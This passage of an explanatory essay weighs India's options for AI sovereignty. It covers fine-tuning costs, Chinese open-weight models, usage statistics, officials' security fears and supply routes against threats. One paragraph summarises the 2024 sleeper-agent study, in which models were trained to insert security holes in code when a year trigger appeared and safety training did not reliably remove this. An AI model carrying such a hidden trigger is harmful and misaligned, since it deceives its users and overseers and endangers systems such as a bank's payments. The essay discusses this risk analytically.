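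Post-training is far cheaper than pre-training. Suppose the Pune hospital's supplier has 5,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each and trains DeepSeek-V3 on them three times, for a total of 30 million tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, the job takes 6 × 37 billion × 30 million, or about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is two millionths of the computation used to pre-train V3. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, this would take less than six GPU-hours and cost about ₹830 at the lowest Indian bid for an H100. If the supplier worked at a twentieth of that efficiency and repeated the job 20 times, it would still pay about ₹3.3 lakh. Doctors who spent ten minutes checking each example would need over 800 hours, so their time would probably cost more than the chips.

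Engineers often save memory with low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. They leave the original parameters alone and train a small correction to them. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the adapted model uses

W + BA

where B has 4,000 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,000 columns. W contains 16 million numbers, while B and A together contain 128,000, or 0.8% as many. The supplier trains only B and A.

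The correction is useless without W, which DeepSeek made. It won't fit DeepSeek's next model either, so the supplier would have to train a new correction each time it upgraded. The 5,000 checked examples could be reused with that model or any other base model, so the data is a more lasting Indian asset than the model.

The supplier could avoid building on a foreign model by starting from an Indian one, such as Sarvam's 105B model, Soket's EKA-1 or, for offline use, ZenteiQ's small Dhīr models. The product would then be wholly Indian but based on a weaker model. Bernstein's remedy fits its demand for Indian foundation models only if some Indian developer keeps training general models good enough to build on.

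### When specialist models win

In 2023, Bloomberg, the financial data company, took the expensive option of training a model from scratch. It trained BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters, on roughly equal amounts of general text and financial documents that the company had collected over four decades. Training used 512 Nvidia A100 chips for about 53 days. The model did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size.

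OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg described BloombergGPT. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and JPMorgan, compared the two models on financial tests. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of conversational questions about company reports, and BloombergGPT answered 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people, companies and places. Bloomberg had the kind of proprietary data that Bernstein recommends, but a larger general model still did better than BloombergGPT on most of the tasks.

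Google had more success with post-training in 2025. It made MedGemma by further training Gemma 3, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on medical material. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, the score rose from about 75% to 88%. DeepSeek's R1, a general model 25 times as large, scored almost three points higher. But Google estimated that MedGemma costs about a tenth as much to run, which would matter to a hospital that asks it thousands of questions a day.

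The Indian results of 2026 suggest that a specialised model can beat foreign models when it does one narrow job on Indian material that foreign developers have collected less of. Sarvam's document reader and Chariot's speech recogniser both fit this description, and their developers rate them above Google's models. Sarvam's general model has no such advantage in programming, where it does badly. A model for reading Marathi prescriptions is therefore a better prospect than one for answering general medical questions.

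Some of the industrial work on Bernstein's list doesn't need a language model. In his Rediff column *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (2026), Rajeev Srinivasan points to older predictive methods for forecasting demand, planning routes and scheduling maintenance. A steel plant can train a small model on vibration readings to predict when a pump will fail. Because the plant doesn't need a foundation model for this, no foreign developer can take the tool away.

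### Chinese models on Indian machines

For work that does need a language model, Chinese developers offer the strongest free base models. Z.ai began releasing GLM-5.2 on Saturday 13 June, the day after the American order to Anthropic. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) thought the unusual weekend launch was meant to exploit the mood against Anthropic. The brokerage Jefferies called the model another "DeepSeek moment". Das reports that Jefferies judged it close to Anthropic's leading systems in business use, at about a quarter of the price per token.

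The list prices roughly support this. According to 许, in *1/6的价格，打爆美国AI护城河*, GLM-5.2 costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.8 costs $5 and $25. The Pune chatbot would cost $52.50 a day with GLM-5.2, which is 23% of the $225 it would cost with Opus. 许 also says Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and sell it.

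Jefferies also cited figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models. In the week to 21 June, Chinese models processed 21.37 trillion tokens there, compared with 5.76 trillion for the leading American ones.

Those figures cover only one marketplace. They exclude tokens that customers buy directly from developers or through cloud platforms, models that companies run on their own machines, and consumer apps, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). For example, they omit a bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud and a hospital that runs a downloaded copy of DeepSeek. Large companies tend to buy directly, so the figures probably understate the use of American models more than that of Chinese ones.

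The national totals may not even cover all usage on OpenRouter. For the week to 22 November, Yicai Global reports 111 trillion tokens for Chinese models, 19 trillion for American ones and 210 trillion for the whole platform. The first two figures seem to count only the nine most used models, which leaves about 80 trillion tokens not assigned to either country.

Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. If Chinese tokens in June had cost a quarter as much as American ones, the American models would have brought in slightly more revenue, since 5.76 × 4 is 23.04. Yicai Global itself says American and other foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable tasks, and Chinese developers struggle to turn their traffic into revenue. None of these figures shows how much of the traffic comes from India.

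Downloads capture some of the use that OpenRouter misses. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads in a March 2026 Hugging Face study, according to *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026). In its report on the world market, Bernstein expected Chinese companies to win a 35% to 40% share, according to *AI Market Split* (ANI, 2026).

A hospital would rarely want to run a model this large by itself. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, more than eight H100s can hold. Renting nine H100s at E2E's ordinary price would cost about ₹54,000 ($570) a day, including the hours when no patient was using the chatbot. Buying the chatbot's tokens from the DeepSeek models that Microsoft hosts would cost $6 to $62 a day.

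Indian users can avoid this waste by sharing one copy of a model. Sarvam's Token Factory runs Chinese models on privately financed chips in India and already processes over 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). That is as many tokens as 18,000 Pune chatbots would use. The hospital would depend on Sarvam for the service, but if Sarvam raised its price, another Indian company could offer the same model.

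The day after the launch, Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported a warning from Sarvam's co-founder, Raghavan, about dependence on foreign models. He was more consistent than his critics allowed, because the hosting service removes the risk of disconnection and keeps data in India, though it leaves the country dependent on China for the next model. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan blame Sarvam's choice on a lack of policy and say India's AI industry needs companies that run models, among others.

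Cheap models may also deepen India's dependence on chips. Jefferies expects more companies to run models on their own machines and demand for hardware to grow as AI gets cheaper, according to China Money Network's *China’s Cheaper AI Models Challenge Western Leaders in the Enterprise Market* (2026). An Indian bank that switched from Claude to GLM-5.2 running in its own data centre would buy American GPUs instead of tokens from an American developer.

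An Indian company that adapted a DeepSeek model might also be unable to sell the result to American federal agencies. The American restrictions on DeepSeek cover products built with its technology as well as its chatbot, according to Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

### If China stops publishing

India would keep every model it had already downloaded. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article, notes that nobody can "unexport" published parameters, so new limits would affect only later models. A copy of V3 fits on an ordinary hard disk, so India could store several generations of models and the software that runs them at almost no cost. It would also keep DeepSeek's published methods and the skills of the engineers who had adapted its models.

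The copies would become outdated, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was already 11 months behind the best American model in June. Post-training can teach an old model about new medicines or tax rules, but it can't easily match the gains from a better pre-training run. Developers outside China, such as Nvidia, Google and Mistral, also publish open-weight models, and Indian companies could switch to those. If they stopped too, India would have to rely on Sarvam and other Indian developers to produce a successor.

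The Hindustan Times article predicts that China could restrict access to its leading models within 18 months, by January 2028. It notes that China exported gallium, germanium and antimony freely until it decided that they were strategic. The article also argues that Beijing has a political motive, since it may not want to keep exporting models that give the world unflattering accounts of China. In the article's tests of Chinese open-weight models, the developers' own services censored answers, while copies on other hosts tended to answer the same questions neutrally. IANS's *Chinese govt fears open-source AI could undermine information control* (2026) describes a report that finds a similar worry inside the Communist Party.

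China also has reasons to keep releasing open-source models. Free models attract foreign users to companies that can't easily outspend OpenAI, and the commerce ministry's October proposal would approve open-source releases automatically. That proposal makes the 18-month forecast, which is a guess about politics, look too pessimistic for now. But storing copies of the models and training engineers take time, so India would have to start before it knew whether the forecast was right.

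### What worries Indian officials

One worry is that officials could reveal secrets through the questions they ask an LLM. Bordoloi (2025), in *GoI afraid of using foreign GenAI in absence of Indian ones*, gives the example of a senior defence official who repeatedly asks about the range and abilities of hypersonic missiles. Even if the official never uploads a secret document, the company that runs the model could work out what India's defence ministry is thinking about.

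Companies have a commercial version of this worry. In IMA India's *Renting Intelligence* (2026), Vishal Dhupar, who runs Nvidia's business in South Asia, says Indian companies help foreign providers improve their models and then pay to use them. Nvidia sells the chips that companies need to run their own models, so Dhupar has a commercial interest in the argument. The argument also applies less to large customers, whose contracts commonly forbid the provider from training on their data.

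Running a downloaded model on Indian machines solves both problems, because the model's developer never sees the questions. Many Indian companies and regulators still avoid Chinese models because they fear a backdoor. The Hindustan Times article says they are confusing the models with Chinese hardware, and compares the developer to a textbook author, who plays no part when someone reads the book abroad.

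The textbook comparison is too generous, since an author can put a deliberate mistake in a textbook. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A model with such a trigger could run on a sealed server in Bengaluru, send no data to China, and still write a weakness into a bank's payment system. The article acknowledges this danger and notes that closed models carry it too, but Indian officials have more reason to fear it from China, given the two countries' military standoffs. A bank can reduce the risk by having engineers and a different model check the code. The danger is small for a chatbot that reminds patients about dressings.

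In November, officials were considering a much broader rule that might ask critical government departments to avoid frontier models from non-Indian companies completely, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Defence organisations are already developing models for machines with no outside connection, and the government has asked them to consider the IndiaAI Mission's models too. As an official worded it, the rule would exclude both ChatGPT and a DeepSeek model running on an Indian army server, although the two carry very different risks.

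One official said some Indian models had reached up to 80% of the capacity of the leading frontier models. The official named no test, and Artificial Analysis's low April scores for Sarvam's models make the figure hard to believe. Departments that had to use Indian models for everything would do some of their work worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. A rule based on where a model runs and what data it handles would protect secrets while restricting ordinary offices less.

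### Indian versions, promises and second suppliers

A foreign company could build a version of its model for India, with better Hindi or Tamil, and run it in an Indian data centre. Neither Das nor IANS lists this among Bernstein's remedies. The closest proposal in Bernstein's earlier work is in its April letter, which suggests that global AI companies list in India and share half the value with the public. That proposal concerns profit and wouldn't change the models. An Indian version would serve users well, but its owner could still withdraw it. Nvidia's plan to improve Indian-language training in its Nemotron models is safer for India because Nvidia publishes the parameters.

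India could also negotiate for access. American officials have already given S. Krishnan an oral assurance that they won't cut off technology once they have provided it. A useful written agreement would also cover future models, set a notice period, and let Indian customers keep using the old model while they moved to another. It would have to bind the American government, because Anthropic can't promise an Indian bank that it will disobey an American order.

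The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in buying this kind of security. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, describes how the country first used both American and Chinese technology, then reduced its Chinese ties after Washington imposed export restrictions in 2023. It has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, including investments in American companies. Joshi thinks the spending has secured reliable access to frontier technology. But the June order covered every foreign national, including Emiratis, and was still in force when the essay came out on 17 June. India has less capital to offer, though its market is valuable to American developers.

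Contracts with several suppliers need no diplomacy, but their value depends on how likely the suppliers are to cut India off at the same time. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 10% chance of doing so in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If a single government order would stop both, the chance is 10%, and the second contract adds no protection. The events of June fell between these cases, since the order applied only to Anthropic but OpenAI also held back its next model. A Chinese or French supplier adds more protection than a second American one.

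A second supplier's model also has to work when it is needed. Models follow instructions differently, so a prompt that makes one send patients with chest pain to a doctor may fail with another. The Pune supplier could send a small share of ordinary questions to its backup model every week and have a nurse compare the two models' answers.

### A country that cannot be switched off

Joshi concludes that even the most capable middle powers cannot achieve complete AI sovereignty. She recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country builds its own capacity in some areas and spreads its partnerships in others, so that no supplier gains too much power over it. Brookings (2026) makes the same recommendation and calls absolute sovereignty impossible, while a later Carnegie Endowment essay argues that full autonomy conflicts with the way countries divide up the production of AI.

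Joshi's main example is the supercomputer that G42 and Cerebras plan to build in India with Emirati money and American chips. Indian rules require the data to stay in the country. The project would give India computing power it could not easily afford, but the country would still depend on American chips. Joshi says American companies also supplied all of the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs.

Chips are the weak point in the Indian case. The Innovator, summarising Brookings, describes India as spreading its dependence by exploring chips from Google, AMD, Cerebras and SambaNova as well as Nvidia. All five companies are American, so one US export rule could stop them all from supplying India. India manages its dependence on models much better, because it can use American, Chinese and French models as well as its own.

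Srinivasan argues that India does not need to win the model race but should be a country that "cannot be switched off". He defines sovereignty as the ability to keep working when a price, a licence or an embargo changes. He wants India to have at least two credible models of its own and tested fallback systems for critical services by 2030.

Srinivasan's standard has a practical advantage over Bernstein's demand for an Indian DeepSeek, which India can only meet or miss as a whole. Officials could test the standard one service at a time by disconnecting the foreign model for a day and checking whether the hospital, court or farm advice line still worked. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work does not need the smartest model, so most of these services would probably keep working with a good fallback. The test is weaker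 for India's IT exporters, because a software company that can keep working with last year's model may still lose its American clients to a rival with this year's.

### Five routes against five threats

The ratings in the table show how well each route would keep Indian users supplied or protected under each threat, not how good the model is. "Strong" means users could carry on much as before, and "weak" means the route would hardly help. A domain-specific model belongs in the fourth row if it starts from a downloaded foreign model and in the fifth if an Indian developer did the pre-training.

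| Route | Hosted access ends | New open releases end | Chips are blocked | Prices rise | Data is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several hosted suppliers | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Negotiated guarantee | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Foreign company's Indian version | Weak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial |
| Open-weight model adapted in India | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong |
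| Full domestic training | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Strong |

If foreign providers end hosted access, downloaded and Indian-made models keep running. Contracts with several suppliers help as long as one supplier answers to a different government from the others. A US guarantee of access might bring some notice, or at least an official to complain to, but Washington could break it. A foreign company's hosted model for India would also stop, even if its servers were in Mumbai.

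If developers stop publishing open-weight models, customers who rent can still get the newest models, including a foreign company's Indian version, but they would lose the cheap competition from open ones. A guarantee helps only if it covers future models, which the assurance to Krishnan does not. Companies that adapt downloaded models would be left with ageing copies. Full domestic training adds the most protection against this threat, because Sarvam or BharatGen could train a successor, even if it started well behind.

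A block on chip exports would reverse the ranking. Hosted models can run abroad, so their Indian users would hardly notice. A foreign company could also move its Indian version abroad if India's data rules allowed it. A guarantee could cover chips, as the Emirati negotiations did. India's existing GPUs would keep running downloaded models for years, but Indian companies could not add many users. Domestic training would suffer most, since each new generation of models tends to need thousands of newer chips in one place.

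Customers with several suppliers can escape one company's price rise but not a general one. A promise of access doesn't cover price, and an Indian version ties its users to one seller. Nobody can raise the price of a model that India has already downloaded, although the electricity and chips needed to run it may become more expensive. Chinese companies' prices for hosted models may also stay low. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimates that they are often 10% to 20% of foreign prices and still leave gross margins of 20% to 40%, according to TechNode's *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). Those margins exclude research costs, so they don't prove that the prices can last. Domestic training gets only a partial rating because someone has to pay for a new model every year or so, and Sarvam still has too few customers to cover that cost.

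Spreading work over several hosted suppliers exposes data to more companies, and a guarantee of access doesn't change where questions are sent. A version hosted in India keeps the text in the country, but American law can require an American company to hand over data it stores abroad. A downloaded or Indian-made model on Indian machines avoids this. The hospital would still have to trust whoever runs those machines, unless it kept them in its own building.
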